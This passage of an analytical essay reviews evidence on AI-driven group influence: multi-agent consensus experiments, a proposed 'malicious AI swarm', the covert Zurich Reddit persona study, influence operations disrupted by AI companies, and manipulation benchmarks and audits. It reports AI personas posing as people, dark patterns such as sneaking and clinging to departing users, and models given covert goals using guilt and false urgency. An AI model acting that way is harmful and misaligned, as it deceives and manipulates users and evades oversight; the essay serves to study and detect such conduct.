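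When agents made up 12.5% of the players, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group. When agents made up a third, the descriptions were 23% less alike, because neither side fully adapted to the other. Agreement recovered when agents made up 75%, but people in those groups had largely adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. Groups with few agents used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while those with many used words like "triangle" and "square". The share of descriptions that compared the shape to a living thing or an object fell from 80% to 5%.

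The agents all ran on the same model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed their wording less than people did. People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but increasingly adopted it as it became the norm. Something similar might happen among people who use the same companion, since they would all hear similar phrases from it. However, players had nothing at stake in what they called a shape, and people would presumably defend their religion or politics much harder. The 12.5% condition also had only three agents, so it is weak evidence of what a small minority of agents can do.

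### When several agents agree

Agreement is good evidence only if the people who agree reached their views independently. Suppose each person is right 60% of the time about some yes-or-no question, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If five people independently give the same answer, the odds that they are right are (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If the five are accounts run by one operator, they count as one opinion at most, so someone who mistakes them for five independent people will be 88% confident when the probability is at most 60%.

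Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether the number of AI agents affects how much they influence people. They had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five agents, which agreed with each person on one issue and disagreed on the other. Several agents shifted opinions more than one did, and people felt more pressure to agree with them. When the agents agreed with someone, that person's views became more extreme.

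The researchers kept the content of the discussions the same regardless of how many agents presented it, so the extra effect probably came from the number of voices rather than the number of claims, which explains much of AI's persuasiveness elsewhere. But five agents had no more effect than three, and more people rejected the five agents' arguments and shifted their views away from them. Each group had only about 30 people, so these differences need to be tested with more people.

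People also seem to be influenced by a unanimous panel of AIs when a question has a right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Small panels made people more accurate than a single AI did, but larger ones didn't improve accuracy further. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much, but a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform.

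Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, followed 127 people through four rounds of group chat with three agents. On factual statements, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents opposed the person throughout. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. In another version, one agent opposed the person from the start and the other two later joined it. People in that version ended up more confident than those who faced one steady dissenter, perhaps because each agent that switched sides seemed to add evidence.

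Lee and Lee had no group that talked to a single agent, so their experiment can't show that three agents are more persuasive than one. Their clearest result is also about how much people's views changed, regardless of direction. Some people moved away from the agents' position, especially when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted and people suspected coordinated pressure.

On this evidence, a handful of personas might achieve most of what a crowd could, which would make it easy for an operator to fake consensus. But one member who openly disagrees might undo much of the effect, and real communities usually have several such members. Participants in these experiments knew they were dealing with AI. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple tasks, so personas that pass as human might have more influence.

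### The AI swarm

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator could manufacture agreement on a much larger scale. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties.

1. The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They pursue shared aims but vary their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses.
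4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate across several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. A persona in a swarm could instead remember what a member wrote last month, reply in the community's own slang and change its approach if people objected. AI companions also have lasting identities and memory, so such a persona could befriend members in private as well as post in public. Schroeder and colleagues write mainly about public discussion, however.

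Evidence supports some of the paper's claims. In experiments, language models have shifted people's deep-seated beliefs, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get them into language models' training data.

The main harms are forecasts, which Schroeder and colleagues call conditional. Swarms might create the illusion of a majority across political divides, stay in communities long enough to change their language, symbols and identity, or harass critics until they leave public life. An operator might even welcome exposure, because people who suspect that everyone online is a bot stop trusting agreement among real people. The paper doesn't present a case in which a swarm with all five properties changed a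 community's beliefs.

Schroeder and colleagues also cite the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a precedent that should lower expectations. 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could make such campaigns cheaper and faster than when humans ran them. That seems right, but cheaper posts don't necessarily reach more people, and limited reach was much of the problem in 2016.

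### The University of Zurich's secret experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI personas through accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, without telling its members. People there post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a comment that makes them reconsider.

According to the team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 possible replies to a post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content, and an account posted the winner, typically after around 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to get a generic reply, a personalised one, or one from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For the personalised replies, a model guessed the poster's gender, age,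 ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

Personalised AI replies earned a delta, the forum's marker for a changed view, 18% of the time. Generic AI replies earned one 17% of the time and AI replies in the community's style 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. According to the draft, forum users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments.

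The Decoder reports that the accounts wrote 1,783 comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes some of their personas, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Forum members hadn't agreed to take part, and the forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

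Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The university said that the researchers wouldn't publish their results and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly.

The main finding, that AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans, needs caution. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply but not to a human reply. Their human figure covers all direct replies to posts, including hasty ones, while each AI reply was the best of 16. They also left out 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered because those posts were later deleted. If users were more likely to delete a post after an argument that went badly, the remaining posts would make the AI look too successful.

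A delta also doesn't show a lasting change of mind, and people on this forum had asked for counterarguments. The false life stories make the results harder to interpret because a comment from a supposed abuse counsellor may persuade readers based on who seems to have written it. The draft doesn't separate this effect from the quality of the argument.

The experiment does show that AI accounts could take part in a large forum for four months without members exposing them. It didn't test synthetic consensus, because the accounts weren't set up to back each other up. It also didn't test rapport, because the accounts replied to individual posts instead of getting to know people over time. Tailoring replies to guesses about posters' personal details hardly helped, which fits the small effect of tailoring in other studies.

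### Operations that companies have caught

Real operators also use AI to run false personas, and AI companies publish reports on some of the operators they catch. OpenAI described seven covert influence operations in three reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026).

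| Operation | What the operators did | Measured reach | Part played by rapport |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", run from several countries | Defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | A few hundred followers per Facebook page, and fewer than ten reactions to a typical post; some articles in regional news outlets | None in its public comments |
| "No Bell", probably Russia | Criticised the US and its allies to African readers | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page and almost none for three others; articles on African news sites | None reported |
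| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar | Supplied posts to accounts on X and Telegram | Between 57 and over 150,000 views for posts written from the same prompt | None reported, though some accounts had large followings |
| "Cyber special operations", China | Attacked dissidents and Japan's prime minister | Over 50,000 posts by one unit, of which fewer than 150 got more than 300 shares or comments | None reported; operators used harassment |
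| "Data Center Bandwagon", probably China | Blamed data centres for Americans' electricity bills | Little or no engagement with most posts | Planned, with no reported effect |
| "Tech and Tariffs", probably China | Criticised American tariffs and technology policy | Little or no engagement with most posts | None reported |
| International Burke Institute campaign, Russia | Promoted a supposed think tank whose index favoured Russia | Few views for typical posts; usually 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel | None reported |

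These figures measure attention, not whether anyone changed their mind. The most informative is probably the range for "Fish Food". Its operator generated seven posts with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most viewed came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed from one with 827. Having an audience mattered far more than having AI write the posts, which is a reason to worry more about someone redirecting a popular companion than about someone creating a thousand fake personas.

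The Chinese operation may have done more damage than its engagement figures suggest. According to reports that its operator asked ChatGPT to edit, some dissidents had posted less or given up after being harassed. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of these claims. If they are true, fake accounts can change a community by scaring away its most active members, without persuading anyone.

Some operators wanted to build rapport. Those behind "Data Center Bandwagon" planned personas that would seem trustworthy and have ordinary daily lives, and posed as Chinese immigrants to encourage a YouTuber to criticise the United States. People involved in "Trolling Stone" also drafted messages inviting women to groups, some of them about yoga, meditation and shamanism. News outlets had reported that the alleged cult used such themes to recruit people, but OpenAI couldn't confirm what the groups were for.

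Rapport was central only in fraud. In a romance scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", a flirtatious chatbot greeted Indonesian men who had clicked on an advertisement. Human scammers using ChatGPT then won the men's trust and pressed them for increasingly large payments. The scammers' fake dating site showed AI-generated announcements congratulating imaginary clients on their prizes. The scam combined a private relationship with a fake crowd, but it aimed to rob people individually. The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

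Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations and fraud, including a network of fake dating apps. An operation Anthropic found in 2025 was more like a swarm. Its operator sold influence to clients and used Claude to decide when fake accounts should comment on, like or share real users' posts. According to Anthropic's full account, more than a hundred personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.

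The low reach of most of these operations is only mildly reassuring. A company sees only what people do with its own models, and probably catches careless operators more often than skilled ones. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, the operators apparently went ahead without it. Some campaigns may also target one small community, where a few hundred views could be enough.

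### Communities that form around an AI

Users who are attached to an AI model can become a group without any fake members. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no warning. Many people protested online, some describing the loss of a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. People organised petitions and campaigned under the slogan "keep4o", but OpenAI retired the model anyway.

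The protests show that people with private attachments to the same AI can quickly start acting together, but not that the AI or its owner directed them. The protesters were acting in their own interest and against the company that controlled the model. Some just preferred GPT-4o for writing or other work and weren't attached to it as a companion.

An operator might deliberately use people's attachment to their companions for political ends. In March 2024 TikTok showed American users a notice urging them to phone Congress about a bill that could lead to a ban on the app, and calls flooded congressional offices. The House passed the bill within a week anyway. A companion could make the same request as a friend would, and might say that it would disappear if the user did nothing. Nobody seems to have tested how many people would act on such a request, or whether lawmakers would take notice.

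*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay by the writer Adele Lopez, describes communities that formed around "spiral" personas. From about April 2025, some people, mostly users of GPT-4o, began posting about personas that they believed had awakened in their chats. The personas used mystical language about spirals and recursion, and many called for AI rights. Users created forums and websites for them and shared "seeds", pieces of text that other people could paste into a chatbot to bring out a similar persona.

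Lopez relied on public posts, which can't show how common such personas are or how they affected people. Users who already held mystical beliefs may have been more likely to bring out these personas and to look for each other, and some users may have been role-playing. Still, these communities had shared beliefs, their own vocabulary and a way of spreading, which is more than any of the exposed influence operations seems to have created.

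### Capture without a captor

Neither the protests nor the spiral communities count as group capture on the definition used here, because no outside operator is known to have planned or controlled them. There is a case for dropping that requirement, just as one can call an AI's behaviour manipulative when nobody intended it. Training on approval may have favoured the warm, agreeable replies that made people attached to GPT-4o. Lopez also suggests that a persona which gets its user to share seeds will become more common than one that doesn't, even if nobody wants this.

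But this kind of selection only explains how a community might arise and grow. Capture also requires that someone can steer it. Nobody could reliably direct how members of the spiral communities vote. Even OpenAI, which controlled the model at the centre of the protests, couldn't stop its users from turning against the company. It seems clearer to call these cases unplanned group influence. They can still do serious harm, for example if members encourage each other to give up friends or medical treatment.

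Communities like these might be easier to capture later because their members already trust the same source. Someone who changed the model or wrote a popular seed could reach many of them at once. Members might notice and reject a large change, as many Replika users did when their companions suddenly behaved differently, but they might not notice a small one.

The table separates what experiments have shown from what people have reported in the world and what remains a prediction.

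| Route | Shown in experiments | Reported in the world | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider nudges many users the same way | One conversation can shift opinions; agents built on one model can pull a group towards their wording | OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT sycophantic for its users in April 2025 | A provider secretly steers a community's beliefs for months |
| An operator puts many false personas into one community | Several agreeing agents can move a person more than one, in small studies | AI accounts passed as people on r/ChangeMyView; exposed influence operations mostly had little reach | Swarms create a lasting synthetic consensus and capture communities |
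| Attached users organise around an AI | A warm AI increases individual attachment; no experiment has tested the effect on groups | Users protested over GPT-4o and formed communities around spiral personas, with no known planner | An operator takes over such a community or mobilises it for a cause |

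## How large the effect on a population could be

The other half of the fifth premise is that a companion could shift a whole population by moving many people a little. Several researchers doubt that AI persuasion will achieve much on this scale, and simple arithmetic mostly supports them. If an operator used a companion to hold one persuasive conversation each with a fifth of its users, average opinion among all the users might shift by 2.6 points at first, and the shift might be 0.4 points several months later. The effect on a whole country would be smaller, though even a small average shift could matter in a close vote.

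### The sceptics' case

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that persuasiveness is easier to achieve than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Most experiments avoid the problem of getting attention by paying people to talk, and the UK AI Security Institute considers it unclear to what extent people would choose to have such long, fact-filled conversations.

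One small test suggests that few people would accept an invitation to talk with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta advertisement that offered people $1 to talk with one. Fewer than 1% of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement sent the chatbot two or more messages.

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A message that moves a million people by one point has 20 times the total effect of one that moves 10,000 people by five. The political scientist Alexander Coppock similarly finds that people who see a message move towards it by small, similar amounts,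 and he thinks researchers know little about what wins attention.

Effects also fade. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,104 Democrats talked with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made people feel warmer towards them, but most of this effect was gone a week later.

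Finally, rivals respond with their own arguments. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a single article or video clip from a partisan news outlet could still affect opinions about a week later, but it also cites earlier research in which opposing arguments undermined such effects.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch's (2026) best guess is that AI is more persuasive overall than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional. Lab experiments alone would suggest a higher rating, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved outside them.

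That is a good reason to doubt that campaign chatbots are already changing elections. But the lack of visible effects is only weak evidence about companions, because perhaps nobody has tried using them for mass influence.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of persuading voters with a chatbot and with ordinary advertising. In two experiments with 10,417 Americans, chatbots built on Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. In the first experiment, both raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

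The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of one view or conversation divided by the share of people it persuades. The researchers recruited people in three ways to find the cost of a conversation.

| Method | Cost of one view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
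| Chatbot advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot with participants from Prolific, a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The range for chatbots is $48 to $75 in the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

These figures make chatbots look cheaper than they probably are. Participants in the experiments were told to watch the video carefully, so Chen and colleagues assumed that a real advertisement would have only 1% of the measured effect, the lowest figure that any of 12 experts gave them. But they assumed that a chatbot would keep its full effect outside the experiment, which they acknowledge may be too generous.

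The median expert thought an advertisement would keep 14% of its effect, putting its cost at about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept 14%, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. People who choose to start a conversation may be more attentive than people waiting for a video to begin, so the reduction for chatbots may be smaller. But even with no reduction, chatbots would cost about seven times as much as advertisements at the experts' median.

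This is still largely true of newer models. In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots had about 1.5 times the effect of a campaign-style video on immigration, but a conversation costs around 50 times as much as a video view.

Chen and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are also easier to scale up. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people, while Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Showing the Meta advertisement to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. This exceeds the 21,000 votes they expect from YouTube only because they sharply reduce the estimated effect of advertisements. With the experts' median estimate, YouTube would produce about 290,000 votes.

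### How people judge political outreach by AI

Using AI might also make people think less of a campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign from the opposing side that wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

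The table shows how much each feature changed people's answers on a seven-point scale, with the American figure first and the British one second.

| Judgement | Persuading instead of informing | AI instead of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Outreach has a positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
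| I would avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation behind it | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willing to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

People disapproved of AI outreach but were no less willing to take part in it. The two AI figures for willingness, and the American figure for persuasion, could easily be due to chance. Compared with other people in the UK, those who usually avoid political conversations were somewhat more open to a chatbot relative to a person. AI outreach may therefore harm a campaign mainly by damaging its reputation, rather than by leaving it with fewer people to talk to.

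The combined penalty for AI and persuasion was not larger than the sum of the two separate penalties, although the researchers had expected it to be. In the UK, some of the penalties partly overlapped. Participants only read a short description, though, and might react differently to a real chatbot that argued with them.

### A simple formula

One can estimate the effect on a companion's users by multiplying three numbers:

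average shift = share of users reached × shift per conversation × share that lasts

In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues measured a shift of 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points, about a seventh as much, months later. If an operator reached 20% of users and shifted them by the same amounts, the average shift across all users would be about 2.6 points at first (0.20 × 12.9) and about 0.4 points months later (0.20 × 1.9). Given the uncertainty in the follow-up, the later average could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 points.

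The calculation makes several assumptions.

1. The 20% is invented. For comparison, 11% of companion users in the Elon University poll had used AI to explore whom or what to vote for.
2. Each person reached has one full conversation on the subject, like the 14-minute ones in the experiment.
3. The companion is as persuasive as the experiment's AI, even if its messages are shorter.
4. Users react like paid volunteers, and the issue is a policy question, not a choice of candidate.
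5. Nobody argues the other side, and the people reached don't persuade their friends.

The result is also an average across the companion's users, not the whole country. Every week, 8% of British adults use AI of any kind for companionship. If the same share of adults used this one companion, the national shift would be about 0.2 points at first and 0.03 points months later. A single company's share would probably be lower.

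Economists often run this kind of calculation backwards, dividing the change in a population by the share of people a message reached to get a persuasion rate. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, shows how much that rate depends on the assumed reach. If the rhetoric could have reached everyone, it persuaded 0.94% of the people who wouldn't otherwise have donated. If it could have reached only a tenth of people, the rate was about 9.45%. Anyone trying to work out afterwards how persuasive a redirected companion had been would also need to know how many users it had reached, and only the company might know that.

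### Changing the assumptions

The next table varies how many users the operator reaches and how much opposition it meets.

| Scenario | Average shift at first (points) | Average shift months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of users reached | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 5% reached | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 50% reached | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 20% reached, but a quarter of them refuse to budge | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 20% reached, and an equally persuasive rival reaches 10% | 1.3 | 0.2 |

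A rival that reached as many users as the operator would cancel the average shift, although individuals might still end up with different views.

The effect of repetition is harder to estimate. Suppose again that the companion returns to the subject every month and that 40% of any shift survives until the next conversation. If every conversation adds another 12.9 points, the average across all users would eventually swing between 4.3 points just after a conversation and 1.7 just before the next. If later conversations add only half as much as the first, the average would swing between 2.2 and 0.9. Repetition would then stop most of the first conversation's shift from disappearing, but wouldn't make it larger.

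The second version may be more realistic. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second dose of partisan news added less than the first, and another in which repetition added nothing. They tried to measure whether effects accumulate, starting with 7,393 people, and concluded that a reliable test would need more participants than is realistic. Conversations with AI have larger effects than short news articles, so a test of repeated conversations should need far fewer people. Hackenburg and colleagues name such a test as a priority for future research.

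### What changes when the persuader is a companion

A companion's users already talk to it, so getting their attention is much less of a problem and most of the cost disappears. In the study by Chen and colleagues, running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, the same as one view of an advertisement, and nearly all the rest of the money was spent on finding people. Without that expense, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from between $48 and $74 to about $1, or to about $7 if only 14% of the effect carried over to real life.

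An outsider would first have to gain control of a companion service. If the buyer of Character.AI reached a fifth of its 12 million monthly users and persuaded 5% of them on some question, the $32 million bid would work out to about $270 per person persuaded. That is more than the study's estimate for advertising, and many of those people would live outside the target country or be too young to vote. But the buyer would also own a business and could try to influence the same users again.

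The argument that exposure matters more than persuasiveness is a good reason not to worry much about a very persuasive chatbot that hardly anyone uses, but it also makes a popular companion more worrying, even if the companion is only moderately persuasive.

Still, a user's attention to a companion may not extend to politics. Someone who came to talk about her divorce may change the subject if the companion brings up planning law. The operator could wait for users to raise political questions, but it would then reach fewer people. It could instead have the companion make brief remarks over many weeks, but these might persuade less than the long conversations in the experiments.

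A companion would still compete with other influences. A rival campaign can't easily get into a private chat, so the companion's arguments may go unanswered for a while. But its users also watch the news and talk to their families, and many use a second chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides have equally good AI, power may move to the companies that supply it, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A companion's developer would have this power as well as control over the audience.

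There is no evidence that changes of opinion last longer when a companion causes them. A companion can renew the effect more cheaply than a campaign can, but each new attempt gives the user another chance to notice the influence.

Users' resistance may be the most important remaining limit, and it depends heavily on what they know. In the experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the warning that made a chatbot less persuasive included the chatbot's actual instructions, and a banner repeated the warning during the chat. It worked even though the researchers had chosen issues on which AI had been especially persuasive before. A secret operator would give no such warning and, until discovered, would avoid the public penalties that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured. After a discovery, users might be much angrier with a companion they had trusted than with a campaign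 they had never heard of, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### When a small average matters

A shift of 0.4 points on a scale of agreement isn't the same as 0.4% of the vote, and most people's votes don't depend on any one policy. But a small number of votes may be enough to change a result. Suppose 10 million people vote in an election, 500,000 of them use the same companion, and an operator reaches 100,000 of those users. If one in a hundred of the people reached switches sides, that is 1,000 votes, which changes the margin by 2,000. Nearly every national election is decided by more than that, but a change of that size would have been enough in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush's official margin of 537 votes decided the presidency.

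An operator can't know in advance that an election will be so close, but it could improve its chances by concentrating on users in marginal areas, since many people tell a companion where they live. However, campaigns spend most of their money in those areas, so the companion would face the strongest competition there.

Small groups are easier targets because one companion might reach nearly all of their members. If everyone in a professional association of 300 people used the same companion, and it raised a coming vote with each of them, the formula would give an average shift of 12.9 points at first, not 2.6. Synthetic consensus could increase the shift if members also saw fake colleagues agreeing. No national poll would detect a change among 300 people.

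A small average shift can also hide large changes in a few people, such as the one extra case of possible dependence for every 23 users of a warm AI. Among a million users, an average shift of 0.4 points could come from 4,000 people moving from one end of the scale to the other. If the question were whether to keep taking a prescribed medicine, those 4,000 reversals would be far worse than a slight shift in everyone.

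## How to test whether a system supports or manipulates

The argument's last premise is that safeguards do not prevent any of this. Laws and company rules can only work if somebody can tell when a companion is manipulating its users. Current tests catch crude tactics in short exchanges, and comparing a companion's conversations with and without a hidden aim can expose even a fairly small bias. But there seems to be no published test of a companion that has talked with its users for months and remembers their history.

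### From criteria to measurements

The criteria for manipulation are whose aim an influence serves, whether the user knows it, whether it exploits a weakness, whether she can refuse, and whether she would endorse it. To apply them, an auditor needs things to count or compare.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Response when the user wants to leave | Say goodbye at various points and count replies that try to prolong the chat | Guilt, pleading or teasing, especially with lonely users |
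| Effect of a sponsor or political aim | Run the same conversations with and without the aim | Different advice, or the same advice with facts missing |
| Encouragement of other relationships | Have the user mention an invitation, or a quarrel with a friend | Replies that run the friend down or offer the companion instead |
| Disclosure of aims | Ask who pays for a recommendation and what instructions cover the subject | A false denial |
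| How users fare over weeks | Assign people to groups at random and follow them | Less time with friends, or approval that vanishes after a break |

The farewell tests on six companion apps show that the first of these is easy to measure. The last is the hardest, and it depends on what the companion is compared with. Knox and colleagues define harm as leaving people worse off than they would have been either without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one, so a trial would need three groups. A companion that cheers people up a little could still count as harmful if a less clingy version would have done them more good.

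### Benchmarks

The benchmark *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with the same 660 prompts, written to provoke six "dark patterns", which are designs that steer users against their own intentions. The patterns included favouring the developer's products, posing as a person, and "sneaking", which means changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it. Three of the tested models also judged every reply.

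On average, 48% of replies showed the pattern the prompt was meant to provoke. The figure ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking appeared in 79% of the relevant replies, "user retention" in 77% and sycophancy in 13%.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompts were adversarial, so 48% isn't the rate in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues also took only one reply per prompt, so their results can't show whether a model keeps pushing after a user refuses. They count attempts to foster a sense of friendship as user retention, but companions are meant to offer friendship, so a high score wouldn't separate a good companion from a manipulative one. The criterion may be fair for an office assistant.

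Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built *INTIMA*, a benchmark for companionship. They started from 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional ties to chatbots, listed 31 things such users do or say, and had language models write 368 prompts that imitate them. A judge model rated each reply for behaviour that deepens the bond, such as excessive agreement or follow-up questions that prolong the chat, and for behaviour that sets boundaries, such as pointing the user towards other people.

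All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested deepened the bond with users more often than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 did so most and Phi-4 least. Replies that presented the AI as better than human company were the rarest kind. The researchers worry most that boundaries weakened as users became more vulnerable, though this varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted being treated as a person more than the others did when users talked about love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when they talked about grief or loneliness. o3-mini set more boundaries on those prompts.

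When a user mentioned anxiety and depression, Phi-4 recommended a professional and Claude told the user that the feelings were valid. It isn't obvious which model behaved better, and many people would want both responses. The benchmark is useful for describing a companion's style, but a reply isn't manipulative just because it deepens a bond.

Both benchmarks rely on AI judges. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used three judges instead of one to apply the INTIMA ratings to successive messages in which simulated users disclosed more about themselves. The three judges each chose a different rating in only about 1.6% of cases, so they are fairly consistent, although models trained on similar text could share the same mistakes.

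### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

A benchmark can't show whether anybody changes their mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both manipulative tactics and their effects in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked about it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while others read cards that favoured one side.

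Both versions of the model had a covert goal. One was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, while the other was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A judge model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other.

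Yet on policy, the two versions didn't differ detectably in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to agree to sign a petition. An auditor can therefore count tactics to learn how a system treats people, which matters in itself, but the count is a poor guide to how much the system influences them. Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

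The results also varied with the subject and the country. Compared with the cards, the AI did best on investments and worst on supplements. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already leaned towards. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A system that passes a test on one subject in one country may therefore still fail on another subject or in another country.

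The main gap in these experiments for judging companions is that every AI participants talked to had a covert goal. The experiments show what such an AI adds to a set of slanted cards, but not what the covert goal adds to an ordinary conversation. Akbulut and colleagues also say that companionship and romance settings still need testing.

### A worked example

An auditor can isolate the effect of a hidden aim by comparing two copies of a system that are identical except for that aim. For example, a companion's owner might take money from a lender. The auditor gives both copies the same model, persona and memories, then adds one line to the second copy's system prompt telling it to favour this lender when money comes up. Simulated users then tell both copies about the same problem, such as overdue rent or a broken boiler.

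Each pair of conversations starts identical but diverges as soon as the replies differ. The auditor can prevent this by having the user send the same messages whatever the companion replies, but this makes the conversation stilted. It is probably best to run some pairs with fixed messages and others in which the user responds to what the companion says.

The simplest comparison is how often each copy recommends the lender. The auditor would also check whether the second copy leaves out the interest rate, brings up the loan just after the user says she is frightened, drops the subject when she says no, and discloses the arrangement when she asks.

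Suppose the first copy recommends the lender in 10% of conversations, because it is sometimes a sensible choice. If the second copy recommends it in 30%, an auditor who runs 200 conversations with each copy will almost certainly detect the difference. If the second copy recommends it in 14%, the auditor will miss the difference about three times in four, and would need about 1,000 conversations with each copy for an 80% chance of detecting it. In the study of campaign costs, running a chatbot cost 5 cents per conversation. At that rate, 2,000 conversations would cost about $100.

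This shows how the companion would respond to such an instruction. To find out whether the real product already contains one, the auditor has to compare it with a copy without one, and could miss an instruction that is there or report one that isn't.

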